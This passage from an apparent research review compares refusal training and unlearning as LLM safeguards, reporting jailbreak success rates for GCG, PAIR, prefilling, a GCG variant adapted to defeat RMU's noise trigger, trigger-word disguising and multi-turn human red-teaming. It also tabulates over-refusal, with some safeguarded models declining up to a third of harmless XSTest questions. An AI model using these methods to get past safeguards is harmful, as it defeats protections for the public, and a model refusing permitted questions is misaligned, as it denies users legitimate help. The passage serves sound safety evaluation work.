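The models in the two DPO rows were trained on the same refusals and harmful answers and differed only in $\beta$, but GCG succeeded 34% of the time against one and 2% of the time against the other.

The DPO loss shows why $\beta$ matters so much. Let $g = \log r_s - \log r_h$ be the gap that training has opened between the refusal and the harmful answer. With the loss scaled as before, the strength of the push on a pair is

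$$\sigma(-\beta g) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\beta g}}.$$

The push starts at 50% and drops to 1% when $g$ reaches about $4.6/\beta$. If $\beta$ is 1, that happens once the probability of the refusal relative to the harmful answer has grown by a factor of 99. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the factor is about $10^{20}$.

Making a refusal likelier can supply only part of a gap that large, because its probability cannot rise above one. If a particular refusal had a probability of $10^{-10}$ before training, it can become at most $10^{10}$ times likelier. With $\beta$ at 1, that increase is more than enough, and the harmful answer may stay as likely as it was. With $\beta$ at 0.1, training keeps widening the gap until the harmful answer has also become at least $10^{10}$ times less likely. With a small $\beta$, DPO therefore has to suppress the harmful answer as well as make refusals likelier.

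Zhang and colleagues measured this suppression by perplexity. If a model gives the $N$ tokens of an answer the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, each one conditional on the tokens before it, then

$$\text{perplexity} = (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_N)^{-1/N}.$$

Higher perplexity means the model is less likely to give that answer. On harmful answers to the unseen requests, Llama 3.1's perplexity was 1.71 in the baseline, 1.74 after SFT and 2.2 after DPO with a large $\beta$. It was about 34,000 after RMU and ranged from about 590,000 to 1.8 million after Safe Unlearning, circuit breakers and DPO with a small $\beta$.

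The tiny change in perplexity under SFT is consistent with a safeguard that acts only on the first words of a reply. If training made the first token of a 200-token answer a hundred times less likely and left the rest unchanged, perplexity would rise by a factor of $100^{1/200}$, or about 1.02, which would take it from 1.71 to 1.75. Such a safeguard would also explain why prefilling beat SFT so easily, since an attacker who supplies the first words skips the only part of the reply that training has changed.

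Perplexity doesn't fully predict attack success. On Mistral it was about 4,600 after RMU and only 40 after DPO with a large $\beta$, but the two models had similar attack success rates. Attack success seems to depend on how a method suppresses harmful answers as well as how much it suppresses them.

### Which side gets the credit

Zhang and colleagues classify methods by how far they suppress harmful answers, so they count DPO with a small $\beta$ as unlearning. This nearly guarantees that unlearning will outperform refusal training in the comparison, because refusal methods that suppress harmful answers well are reclassified as unlearning and only those that fail still count as refusal training.

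Other researchers distinguish unlearning from refusal training differently. *DualOptim+* (2026) treats safety alignment as an unlearning task and describes ordinary SFT on refusals as "targeted unlearning". By that definition, the worst performer in the table would count as an unlearning method. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) keeps the two separate and combines a strengthened form of refusal training with NPO, on the grounds that refusal training does not directly remove harmful knowledge.

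Grouping the methods by their losses avoids the argument over what to call them. SFT, which only teaches refusals, did badly. Every method that strongly suppressed the harmful answer did well, including one that safety researchers ordinarily use to teach refusals. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a loss that makes harmful answers less likely works better than one that only teaches refusals, when both are trained on the same 100 requests, but it is much weaker evidence that unlearning as a whole works better than refusal training.

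Safe Unlearning's loss combines unlearning with a refusal term. When the researchers removed that term, both models answered harmful requests with meaningless repetition. RMU and circuit breakers had no refusal term here and still resisted most attacks, so refusals were not essential to the low attack success rates, though they did give users a readable reply.

### Why training on theft affected bomb-making

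The 100 test requests covered harms that the models had not trained on, but the safeguards still worked. Zhang and colleagues call this a ripple effect, in which a model that unlearns the steps for theft may also lose the steps for making a bomb.

Their explanation starts with the activations of the original models, drawn as a flat map with a technique called t-SNE. Plain harmful questions sit together on this map. Wrapping them in jailbreak templates moves them away into new clusters, so a model that has learned to refuse the plain questions may not recognise the wrapped ones. Harmful answers also sit together, apart from harmless ones. Training against some of them can therefore affect their neighbours, whatever question led there. (Maps of this kind keep near neighbours together but distort longer distances, so they are better for suggesting an explanation than for proving one.)

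Similarities in the wording of harmful answers also help. Many harmful plans share steps, such as using a false identity, and many begin with the same agreeable phrase. Safe Unlearning made such openings very unlikely in replies to harmful requests. On one unseen request, the probability of the opening fell from 0.23 to less than one in ten billion. For a question about business etiquette in Japan, the probability of a similar opening fell only from 0.934 to 0.928.

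This looks more like a change in behaviour that depends on context than like forgetting. The training data on theft did not include facts about explosives, and it is hard to see how removing one set of facts would remove the other. Similarly, suppose the publisher trains its chatbot to forget the murderer in one novel, and the chatbot then stops naming the murderer in novels that were never in the forget set. It has most likely learned to avoid spoilers.

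Two further results support the same interpretation. GPT-4o wrote 100 harmless questions that draw on knowledge close to the unlearned answers, such as how cash machines work or how a city supplies its water. After Safe Unlearning, Llama 3.1 still gave useful answers to 97% of them and Mistral to 99%. But Llama 3.1 also refused 29.6% of the 250 harmless questions in XSTest, which are written to sound dangerous. The model kept the related knowledge but refused many questions with alarming wording, as one would expect if training had made it more sensitive to what sounds harmful. The safeguard can still be useful, but the ripple effect is not evidence that the knowledge has gone.

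### Over-refusal and the requests that still got through

The methods that resisted attacks about equally well differed greatly in how often their models declined harmless questions. The table shows the share of XSTest questions that each model declined.

| Added training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dialogues only | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| SFT | 5.6% | 4.4% |
| DPO, large $\beta$ | 17.6% | 8.8% |
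| DPO, small $\beta$ | 24.4% | 35.6% |
| RMU | 2.0% | 11.6% |
| Circuit breakers | 10.0% | 5.2% |
| Safe Unlearning | 7.2% | 29.6% |

DPO with a small $\beta$ resisted attacks on both models but also refused many harmless questions. Safe Unlearning had this problem only on Llama 3.1. Circuit breakers best balanced resisting attacks with answering harmless questions on Llama 3.1. However, a count of refusals would miss any harmless question that a model answered with nonsense, and circuit breakers produced nonsense more often than Safe Unlearning when under attack.

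Circuit-breaker figures in other studies also need some care. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) notes that the public circuit-breaker models had XSTest questions in their training data, and its experiments use versions retrained without those questions. Zhang and colleagues also trained their own circuit-breaker models, with ordinary dialogues as the retain set.

PAIR was the most successful attack against nearly every strong safeguard. Many of the requests that got through asked for open-ended persuasion, such as an article claiming that a genocide's death toll was inflated. Training a safeguard on one dishonest article does little to prevent another, because two such articles on the same subject may share almost nothing. Different answers to a request for bomb instructions overlap more, since they draw on a fairly small set of facts.

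The researchers found more weaknesses by running GCG against Safe Unlearning on 240 questions from AIR-Bench 2024, a benchmark built from regulations and company policies. Some failures involved unstated harms, such as a request to sort people's profiles by nationality. In others, the harm depended on the circumstances, as with instructions for a chemical sprayer, which may help a gardener or a poisoner. Neither kind of failure involves a definite body of dangerous knowledge to remove, so a developer would need some other safeguard.

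### A different order in medical and mathematical models

In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) also trained models with DPO and with unlearning from the same starting points, and DPO did better on the medical models. They specialised each of four small chat models from the Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2 families for medicine and, in a separate experiment, for mathematics.

Their plain unlearning ran gradient ascent on 40,000 harmful examples while training on the medical or mathematical data to be retained. DPO used 40,000 preference pairs and the same kind of retain data. The researchers also adapted Eraser and SKU, two methods designed to handle disguised requests better. SKU trains a temporary model to give harmful answers, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model.

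For the attacks, they combined 100 harmful questions with 20 fixed jailbreak prompts to make 2,000 inputs, then repeated the process with another 217 questions. They used the safety classifier ShieldLM to judge the replies. The table gives the attacks' success rates on the first set. "Specialised only" means they trained the model only on the medical or mathematical data.

| Domain and model | Specialised only | DPO | Plain unlearning | Eraser | SKU | Exclusive Unlearning |
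|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, Llama 1B | 48.6% | 6.7% | 21.0% | 17.2% | 11.9% | 0.0% |
| Medicine, Llama 3B | 60.3% | 3.5% | 25.5% | 0.7% | 7.6% | 0.1% |
| Medicine, OLMo 1B | 39.2% | 20.8% | 22.5% | 7.3% | 6.2% | 0.0% |
| Medicine, OLMo 7B | 45.9% | 28.6% | 42.1% | 45.1% | 7.0% | 0.3% |
| Mathematics, Llama 1B | 73.1% | 16.3% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
| Mathematics, Llama 3B | 29.4% | 8.7% | 10.7% | 0.0% | 8.1% | 0.1% |
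| Mathematics, OLMo 1B | 55.8% | 19.6% | 0.0% | 45.5% | 6.1% | 0.0% |
| Mathematics, OLMo 7B | 54.5% | 28.5% | 42.0% | 29.3% | 3.6% | 0.0% |

DPO did better than plain unlearning on all four medical models, though the difference on OLMo 1B is too small to mean much. In mathematics, each did better twice. The second set of questions gave the same pattern. Eraser's results varied widely, from 0% to about 45%, while SKU was never the best but stayed below 12%.

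On undisguised harmful questions, however, plain unlearning did better than DPO. It let none through in any of the eight cases, while DPO let through up to 4.6%. Disguising the questions raised the attack success rate against plain unlearning from zero to between 10% and 42% in six of the eight cases, even though unlearning was supposed to make wording irrelevant.

The near-perfect last column belongs to the researchers' own method, which turns the usual approach around. The developer specifies only what the model should keep, and training makes it forget everything else. The forget set is text that the model itself generates, and the loss is

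$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta} \log \pi_\theta(x) \;-\; (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r} \log \pi_\theta(x),$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. The first term is smallest when the model spreads its probability evenly over every possible next token, so that its output is gibberish. The second keeps it fluent in the chosen domain. A separate check then looks at how evenly the model has spread its probabilities in a reply. If they are close enough to even, a fixed refusal replaces the gibberish. Plain unlearning and Eraser had the benefit of the same check.

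The models lost nearly all their ability outside the domain. After the medical version of this training, OLMo 7B's score on school mathematics problems fell from 71% to 0.4%, and the four models scored 23% to 30% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Sasaki and colleagues recommend the method for specialised tools, not general assistants. They also found that fine-tuning one of these models on 400 everyday instructions raised the attack success rate to about 40%, and concluded that training had suppressed the harmful abilities without fully erasing them.

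### What could account for the reversal

The two studies agree more than their main conclusions suggest, because they compared different losses. Zhang and colleagues got poor results from refusal training with SFT, which Sasaki and colleagues did not test as a safeguard. Sasaki and colleagues used DPO, which also trains the model away from a rejected answer. They tried $\beta$ values between 0.1 and 0.3 and chose 0.3 because it preserved the models' medical and mathematical abilities well enough. Their unlearning method had no refusal term and used none of the techniques specific to RMU or circuit breakers.

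Other experiments suggest that training a model against harmful answers, without also training it on safe ones, is unreliable. Ouyang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Level Self-Exposure and Patch*, tested an existing unlearning method as a baseline on Mistral-7B, but did not compare it with a refusal-trained model. GCG succeeded on 41% of requests both before and after unlearning, and a nested-story attack succeeded on 100% both times. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) reports trying NPO without any safe answers. The team had seen NPO do well in experiments by Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, but could not get it to work on their own benchmarks after much tuning and dropped it.

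*Decouple to Forget* (2026) reports a similar result for harmless knowledge. It uses one well-known role-play jailbreak to test models that have unlearned facts about fictional authors. Gradient ascent and NPO prevented the models from revealing the facts but ruined the models' language. DPO, which the paper treats as an unlearning method, was more stable but lost some of the knowledge it should have kept.

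The retain data may matter as much as the loss. Training on harmless medical data, with no safeguard, raised Llama 3B's jailbreak rate from 18.1% to 60.3%, so every safeguard in that experiment had to counteract data that weakened refusals. The medical data also trains a model to follow many kinds of instruction, whereas the mathematical data consists of problems to solve. Disguised requests may resemble the medical data more, which could explain why plain unlearning did so much better in mathematics on the two smallest models. It doesn't explain the result for OLMo 7B, which was jailbroken about 42% of the time in both domains.

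Sasaki and colleagues looked for the cause in the activations of their smallest Llama model. Plain unlearning had worked in the region where harmful questions lie, but jailbreak wording moved those questions towards the region of everyday requests, and unlearning failed on some of them. Zhang and colleagues had explained the failure of SFT in almost the same way. Training against a harmful answer always presents it after some question, so a model can lower the loss by avoiding the answer only after questions of that kind. In that case, unlearning depends on recognising the question, as refusal does.

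The studies differ in other ways that could affect how the methods rank. One used 100 harmful requests for training and the other 40,000. One optimised prompts against each model, and the other used the same 20 prompts throughout, which may have been easier for DPO to resist. The judges and model sizes also differed. Plain unlearning used the same weight $\lambda$ as Exclusive Unlearning in every case, and might have done better with a weight chosen for it. Nobody has changed these factors one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

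### Jailbreaks from several families

*JPU* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) tests a wider range of jailbreaks on the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. It applies six attack methods to 50 harmful requests, producing about 70,000 prompts. Some prompts hide the request in computer code, some mutate older templates and some add optimised strings.

Their comparison includes a model trained to refuse with RSFT, which fine-tunes the model against attack prompts in repeated rounds. Unlike the SFT of Zhang and colleagues, RSFT therefore trains on disguised requests. The comparison also includes CKU, an unlearning method that does not change the neurons most closely tied to a model's existing safety behaviour. The last column of the table shows the rate of false refusals on XSTest.

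| Added training | Llama 2, GCG | Llama 2, mixed jailbreaks | Llama 3, GCG | Llama 3, mixed jailbreaks | Llama 3, false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 21.2% | 9.0% | 16.4% | 3.2% |
| RSFT | 2.3% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 15.1% | 6.0% |
| Eraser | 4.6% | 14.8% | 3.5% | 15.9% | 5.2% |
| Safe Unlearning | 4.4% | 13.5% | 3.3% | 15.7% | 5.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 4.8% | 11.2% | 3.7% | 14.8% | 5.6% |
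| CKU | 4.2% | 8.2% | 2.7% | 14.1% | 5.1% |
| JPU | 0.6% | 4.4% | 1.0% | 12.2% | 1.6% |

Unlearning no longer has a large advantage in these experiments. RSFT resisted GCG better than Eraser, Safe Unlearning, circuit breakers or CKU on both Llama 2 and Llama 3. Against the mixed jailbreaks, it did worse than the other four on Llama 2, while on Llama 3 all five were within two points of one another and barely better than no added training. But RSFT had the highest rate of false refusals on both models, and it lowered Llama 3's conversation score on MT-Bench from 8.10 to 7.51, compared with 7.82 for Safe Unlearning.

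These attacks were rather weak, which makes small differences hard to trust. GCG succeeded on only 9.0% of requests against unmodified Llama 3, whereas Zou and colleagues reported 44.5% for refusal-trained Llama 3 on HarmBench's requests. Safe Unlearning's false refusal rate was 5.4%, far below the 29.6% that Zhang and colleagues found on Llama 3.1, so how often it over-refuses must depend heavily on the model and the training settings.

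Wang and colleagues traced the failures of unlearning to the middle layers. The unlearning method Eraser had changed the parameters active for plain harmful requests, but successful jailbreaks relied mostly on other parameters. In later layers, the jailbreaks returned to the path that leads to a harmful answer.

The researchers' own method, JPU, had the lowest success rates in the table. It keeps updating a set of jailbreaks that work on the current model, finds the connections those prompts use, and retrains those connections so that the model refuses. A second loss term pulls the activations towards those of safe replies. The researchers call this unlearning, but no term in the loss directly makes harmful answers less likely, so by its loss JPU is refusal training on fresh jailbreaks, confined to selected weights. JPU also had an advantage on the mixed collection because its training jailbreaks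 came from overlapping attack families and the same set of 50 requests, though the researchers describe the templates as held out.

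## Experiments with attacks adapted to the safeguard

In the experiments described so far, researchers attacked every model with fixed prompts or standard search programs that they had not adapted to the safeguard. Łucki and colleagues adapted one of these programs, GCG, to unlearning and ran it against two unlearned models and one trained to refuse. The attack recovered between about 30% and 70% of the lost accuracy, and neither safeguard resisted it reliably better than the other.

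### Why a failed stock attack is weak evidence

Let $S(a, m)$ be the success rate of attack $a$ against model $m$. A developer wants to know how the model holds up against the best attack within an attacker's reach, which is

$$V(m) = \max_a S(a, m).$$

Running a single stock attack $a_0$ gives only a lower bound on $V(m)$, because $S(a_0, m) \le V(m)$. If the attack fails, the bound is near zero, and $V(m)$ could still have almost any value.

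Comparing two safeguards this way is riskier still, because the lower bound may be close to the true attack success rate for one and far below it for the other. If GCG, which targets refusals, beats a refusal-trained model and fails against an unlearned one, the difference may come from the design of the attack. The bound for circuit breakers turned out to be loose. They stopped most prompt attacks in tests by Zou and colleagues, but *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports a 100% attack success rate against them on HarmBench, using an attacker model that improved through reinforcement learning.

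### How noise defeats GCG without removing knowledge

At each step, GCG uses the gradient to shortlist changes to its attack string. In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) explain why RMU leaves almost no useful information in that gradient.

Write the activations that RMU produces on hazardous text as $M_\theta = c\,u + \varepsilon$, where $c\,u$ is its fixed target and $\varepsilon$ is whatever error training has left. Let $J$ be the attacker's loss and $e_i$ the numerical form of the $i$-th token in the prompt. The later layers see the prompt only through $M_\theta$, and $c\,u$ is constant, so the chain rule gives

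$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial e_i} = \left(\frac{\partial \varepsilon}{\partial e_i}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial J}{\partial M_\theta}.$$

If RMU has worked well, $\varepsilon$ is close to zero whatever the attacker writes, and so is the gradient. GCG's shortlist is then not much better than a random one. (Strictly, the argument needs $\varepsilon$ to change little from one token to another, which is slightly more than needing it to be small.)

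Dang and colleagues concluded that RMU makes a model robust, citing the failed GCG runs of Li and colleagues as support. The derivation explains why the search fails, but it doesn't show whether the facts are still in the weights. If a network overwrites its activations with noise, GCG gets the same flat gradient whether or not the network could have answered without the noise. Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers call this problem obfuscated gradients, and defences that relied on it looked strong until attackers found another way to search.

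Łucki and colleagues found a second reason for GCG's failure. GCG usually searches for a prompt that makes the model begin its response compliantly, on the assumption that the model will then continue to answer. Refusal-trained models often do continue from a prefilled answer. But when the researchers gave the RMU model part of a correct answer, it produced gibberish no matter how much they supplied, so getting a compliant opening would not have helped the attacker.

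They also traced where the noise begins. In a question about virulence factors, the activations at the last layer that RMU had modified varied normally up to the first token of the word "virulence". From there on, nearly all of them pointed in much the same direction, with cosine similarities above 0.8. In this kind of language model, a token can't alter the activations of the tokens before it, so the string that standard GCG adds after the question can't stop the noise from starting.

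The trigger is crude enough that harmless questions can set it off. When asked how to protect oneself from bacteria, the RMU model began with sensible advice about hand-washing and then produced nonsense. But it resisted the simple jailbreaks that the researchers tried by hand, including paraphrases, translation into less common languages and harmful examples in the prompt, so a tester who tried only these would have concluded that RMU was robust.

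### The three models and the adapted attack

The comparison used Zephyr-7B, an open chat model from 2023, and three protected versions of it. One was the public RMU model. The researchers trained the other two, one with NPO plus a retain term and one with DPO, on the questions that GPT-4 had written. About 10,000 questions came from each of four collections of documents, one hazardous and one harmless for both biology and cybersecurity. Half of the DPO training data came from the hazardous questions, a quarter from the harmless ones and a quarter from general conversation.

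They then changed GCG in two ways. They put the string before the question, so that it could act before a hazardous word set off the noise, and they had the search aim for both particular words and internal activations like those of an unprotected model. They optimised the string on six questions that the original model answered correctly and the protected model got wrong, then put it in front of every question in the benchmark.

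Zephyr was trained on conversations with special markers around each turn, known as a chat template. The researchers ran the test with and without the template. The table gives accuracy on WMDP before and during the attack.

| Questions | Unprotected | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 64.4% | 29.9% to 53.9% | 29.5% to 46.0% | 27.9% to 49.0% |
| Biology, chat template | 63.5% | 31.7% to 51.4% | 32.5% to 49.4% | 30.0% to 47.8% |
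| Cybersecurity | 42.6% | 27.7% to 35.3% | 32.7% to 37.0% | 33.5% to 36.7% |
| Cybersecurity, chat template | 41.8% | 28.9% to 33.0% | 31.1% to 36.0% | 34.6% to 36.7% |

For RMU on the first row, the safeguard had lowered accuracy by 34.5 points and the attack restored 24.0 of them, so the recovered share is $24.0/34.5$, or about 70%. The same calculation for the other cells gives:

| Questions | RMU | NPO | DPO |
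|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70% | 47% | 58% |
| Biology, chat template | 62% | 55% | 53% |
| Cybersecurity | 51% | 43% | 35% |
| Cybersecurity, chat template | 32% | 46% | 29% |

DPO has the lowest recovered share on every row except the first, where NPO is the most resistant, DPO is second and RMU is last. Only the first row supports the conclusion that whether unlearning beats refusal training depends on how good the unlearning method is.

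The order changes again when the methods are ranked by accuracy under attack. NPO then does best on the first row, DPO on the second and RMU on both cybersecurity rows. RMU had lowered cybersecurity accuracy more before the attack, so accuracy stayed lower even though the attack recovered a larger share of the loss. Accuracy under attack matters more to a developer worried about misuse, while the recovered share is more useful for judging how much of the apparent forgetting was real.

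A second attack, tailored to RMU alone, used the model's activations to find the words that set off the noise, then disguised them. On the altered biology questions, the RMU model's accuracy came within 2.2 points of the unprotected model's. Similar alterations made at regular intervals, without using the activations, had made no significant difference. The altered questions also raised the accuracy of an RMU version of a larger model, Mixtral-8x7B, by up to 29%, and increased the accuracy of the NPO and DPO models. An attacker could therefore prepare such questions on one model and use them on another.

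### How much the gaps mean

Some of the gaps are tiny. On the biology questions with the chat template, the recovered share is 53% for DPO and 55% for NPO. About six more correct answers out of 1,273 would have closed that gap. Six answers are about 0.5 points of accuracy, and the standard error, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ for an accuracy $p$ on $n$ questions, is about 1.4 points here.

The recovered shares for cybersecurity are less reliable, even though that test has 1,987 questions and a standard error of about 1.1 points. DPO had lowered accuracy by only 7.2 points with the chat template, so a one-point change in accuracy under attack would move its recovered share by 14 percentage points. DPO has the advantage over NPO in that row because it gained about 42 correct answers while NPO gained 97, but its accuracy under attack was still higher than NPO's.

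RMU's larger recovery in biology is the most consistent difference, since it appears both with and without the chat template. However, the researchers had studied RMU closely and adjusted the attack further for it, while they used the general version against NPO and DPO. Some of RMU's apparent weakness may reflect that extra work, and similar effort against NPO or DPO might have recovered more from them too.

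The format of the prompt can matter as much as the attack. Łucki and colleagues first trained a DPO model only on conversations that used the chat template. It scored 28.7% on the biology questions with the template and 46.8% without it, so they trained the final DPO model on both formats. Omitting the template had recovered nearly as much accuracy from the first model as the optimised string later did from the final one. The effect of the optimised strings also depended on the format. One of them brought a model to 51.4% with the template but only 31.2% without it.

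The outcome also varies between runs. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained their own versions of Zephyr-7B and ran the adapted attack on them in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, a later paper with the same lead author as the gradient analysis. Their two versions each of NPO and DPO differ in how the loss keeps the model close to the original on the retain set. One penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities, and the other penalises squared differences between the logarithms of those probabilities. They also trained every model a second time with a little random noise added to the retain-set activations, to make a stray word from the forget set less likely to spoil the answer to a harmless question.

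The table gives their biology results. The unprotected model scored 64.5%, and the recovered shares follow from their accuracies.

| Safeguard | Before attack | Under attack | Recovered share | Recovered share, trained with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.0% | 30.9% | 8% | 36% |
| NPO, divergence | 28.8% | 32.2% | 10% | 58% |
| NPO, squared differences | 27.0% | 52.9% | 69% | 5% |
| DPO, divergence | 29.1% | 43.4% | 40% | 19% |
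| DPO, squared differences | 28.0% | 33.5% | 15% | 52% |

Without the added noise, RMU was the hardest biology model to break here, though it had been the easiest before. The best and worst results in the table both come from the same version of NPO, trained with noise in one case and without it in the other. Dang and colleagues found that the noise did not consistently help or hurt resistance to attempts at recovering knowledge, so these swings more likely reflect whether the search found a good string than real differences in what the models had forgotten. Removing a direction from the activations brought the same RMU model back to 64.0%, so the knowledge was still there and the prompt attack had missed it. A failed adapted attack therefore gives only a lower bound on how much knowledge can be recovered.

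It therefore makes more sense to compare the best result anyone has obtained against each method. Across the two papers, the highest biology accuracy under this attack is 53.9% for RMU, 52.9% for NPO and 49.6% for DPO. The models and the number of tries differed, but the three figures are much closer together than one would expect from any single run.

### Whether unlearning is no different from refusal training

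Łucki and colleagues conclude that existing unlearning methods "are not different from safety training". This implies both that unlearning, like refusal training, hides knowledge that is still in the model, and that it has no practical advantage over refusal training. The researchers are more cautious about the second claim, saying only that their results call such an advantage into question.

There is strong evidence that unlearning hid the knowledge rather than removing it. The prompt attack did not change the weights, and its string was derived from six questions. If the string had only supplied the answers to those six, biology accuracy would have risen by less than half a percentage point. It rose by 24 points for RMU and 16.5 for NPO, so the other correct answers must have come from knowledge still in the models. In the example of the publisher's chatbot, this would be like a string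 derived from six of the author's novels restoring the endings of hundreds of others. Attacks on activations and light fine-tuning also support this conclusion.

The case that unlearning has no advantage is weaker, partly because of how the DPO model was trained to refuse. Its training covered the same topics as the unlearning data. This matched the two methods on subject matter, but such narrow training may also have made the DPO model resist attacks on biology better than a typical chat model would. If so, the test compared unlearning with a stronger baseline than ordinary refusal training.

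The DPO and NPO models were also trained similarly, on the same hazardous questions and with losses that lowered the probability of the same correct answers. DPO's $\beta$ was 0.1 in biology, small enough for training to suppress the harmful answer strongly, and Dang and colleagues list DPO among their unlearning methods. It is therefore not surprising that the two models had similar results. The experiment included no model trained by SFT, the weakest method against stock attacks in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, so it can't show whether unlearning resists adapted attacks better than SFT refusal training does.

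Łucki and colleagues describe NPO as consistently more robust than DPO or RMU, with "signs of deep unlearning", but note that it damaged general ability. Under the prompt attack, however, NPO had a lower recovered share than DPO on only one of the four rows. The biology version of NPO scored 52.1% on MMLU, below RMU (57.1%) and the original model (58.1%) but above DPO (49.7%).

This damage makes the recovered shares harder to interpret, because a model that has become worse at everything will answer fewer hazardous questions even if an attack removes the safeguard completely. A crude correction is to lower the ceiling for each model in proportion to its loss on MMLU, counting only accuracy above chance:

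$$\text{ceiling} = 25 + (64.4 - 25)\times\frac{\text{MMLU after} - 25}{58.1 - 25}.$$

The ceilings are then about 63% for RMU, 57% for NPO and 54% for DPO. Measured against these ceilings, the attack recovered about 72% from RMU, 59% from NPO and 80% from DPO, so DPO moves from second place to last. Nobody knows whether performance on hazardous biology declines in step with MMLU, so these figures shouldn't replace the simpler ones. But they show that NPO's lead over DPO on the first row isn't just a by-product of a weaker model.

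Multiple-choice scoring is also a problem because it gives refusal training no credit for refusals. A DPO model that scores 49% might still decline to give any written explanation, and answer letters alone are of little use to an attacker who wants instructions.

The RMU model, by contrast, may choose the right letter and then write nonsense. Łucki and colleagues collected 24 strings optimised against it and used the original Zephyr to measure how natural its replies were. Fluent, confident answers were fairly easy to get but often wrong. With the chat template, fluency and accuracy improved together only up to an accuracy of about 40%, and the strings with the highest accuracy did not give the most fluent text.

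Producing the string requires the weights of the protected model and of an unprotected counterpart for comparison. Anyone who has the unprotected model can ask it the hazardous questions directly, so the attack is more useful for testing whether knowledge remains than for helping an outsider get it. Li and colleagues intended RMU for models that a company offers as a service, whose users have neither set of weights. The experiment makes RMU hard to trust in a model that anyone can download, but it is less informative about how RMU compares with refusal training when attackers can only send prompts.

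## Red-teaming by human experts over several turns

Customers of a chat service don't have the model weights that the adapted attack of Łucki and colleagues needed, but they can hold a long conversation. A reader who wants the ending of the detective novel can ask the publisher's chatbot about one suspect's alibi, then another's, and never mention the murder. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of attack with human red teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. (The lead author also led the paper that introduced WMDP and RMU.) The red teamers got past each of the five safeguards, including RMU, on at least half of the requests. But they didn't ask a refusal-trained model the questions they asked the RMU model, so the results can't show which safeguard is stronger.

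### The red team and its rules

The red teamers worked for Scale AI, a company that tests models for AI developers, and most had already tested at least three leading language models before release. They could only use a chat window, so they couldn't see the model's probabilities or write the start of its reply, but they could choose among three settings for how much its replies varied.

Human experts tried to get harmful answers from four of the models on 240 HarmBench requests, and each person had at most 30 minutes per request. If the first person got only part of a harmful answer, a second started again without seeing the earlier attempt. A reviewer checked every claimed success and could send the request to a third person, whose work another reviewer checked. A success counted only if GPT-4o also classified the answer as harmful. GPT-4o rejected 6% to 12% of the successes that the human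 reviewers had approved, so the reported success rates are probably a little low.

All four models started from the chat version of Llama-3-8B. One had circuit breakers, and another was Cygnet, which adds further controls on activations. The third used latent adversarial training, in which a model learns to behave safely while an adversary disturbs its activations. The fourth, DeRTa, extends refusal training by teaching the model to refuse even partway through a harmful answer.

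For comparison, the researchers ran six automated single-turn attacks, including GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR. For each request, the "combined" column counts a success if any of the six attacks worked.

| Safeguard | Best automated attack | Six attacks combined | Human red teamers | Average time of a human success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% | 13.9 minutes |
| Latent adversarial training | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% | 17.3 minutes |
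| DeRTa | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% | 12.6 minutes |
| Cygnet | 0% | 0% | 70.4% | 16.5 minutes |

The zeros for Cygnet come from Zou and colleagues, who may have used a different system prompt, so those figures are only a rough guide. On the other three models, people beat the combined automated attacks by 19.6 to 65.4 points.

The automated attacks were also poor predictors of which models people would find hard to break. Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training looked about equally strong against automated attacks, but people broke the second 24 percentage points more often. With 240 requests per model, the standard error of that gap is about 4 points, so luck in the choice of requests can't explain it. Differences in skill among the red-teamers might explain some of it, because different people worked on different models.

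Circuit breakers held up best, but red teamers still got harmful answers to half the requests, even though the method's developers had expected it to stop attacks not yet invented. If circuit breakers count as unlearning, the table could be read as a win for unlearning over DeRTa's refusal training. However, many of the requests test the model's willingness to help more than its knowledge, with 54 on misinformation and 21 on harassment, compared with 42 on chemistry and biology. The researchers also didn't have red teamers attack the original Llama 3, so the table doesn't show how much any safeguard added to that model's existing refusals.

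About 92% of the successful HarmBench attacks took more than one turn. This doesn't prove that the extra turns caused the success, because people could use as many turns as they liked and no group was limited to one. People also had judgment and freedom that the automated attacks lacked, so the gap between human and automated attacks has several causes.

### The RMU model and the biology questions

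Li, Han and colleagues tested unlearning by applying RMU to the same Llama 3 model. Its multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from 70.7% to 28.0%, while its MMLU accuracy fell only from 63.8% to 61.3%. They then removed the options from 43 of the biology questions, so that the model had to write an answer.

The red teamers found it too hard to get the model to answer these questions in 30 minutes. The researchers removed the time limit, let them choose which questions to work on, and stopped after 240 hours in total. They graded the answers by hand because HarmBench's grading instructions don't suit technical biology.

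People succeeded on 22 questions (51.2%). The best single automated attacks succeeded on 5 (11.6%), and the six automated attacks combined succeeded on 11 (25.6%), half as many as people did. About 86% of the human successes took more than one turn.

GCG alone succeeded on 4 of the 43 questions. At that rate, both GCG runs in the original RMU paper would have failed about 82% of the time, though those runs used a different, larger model.

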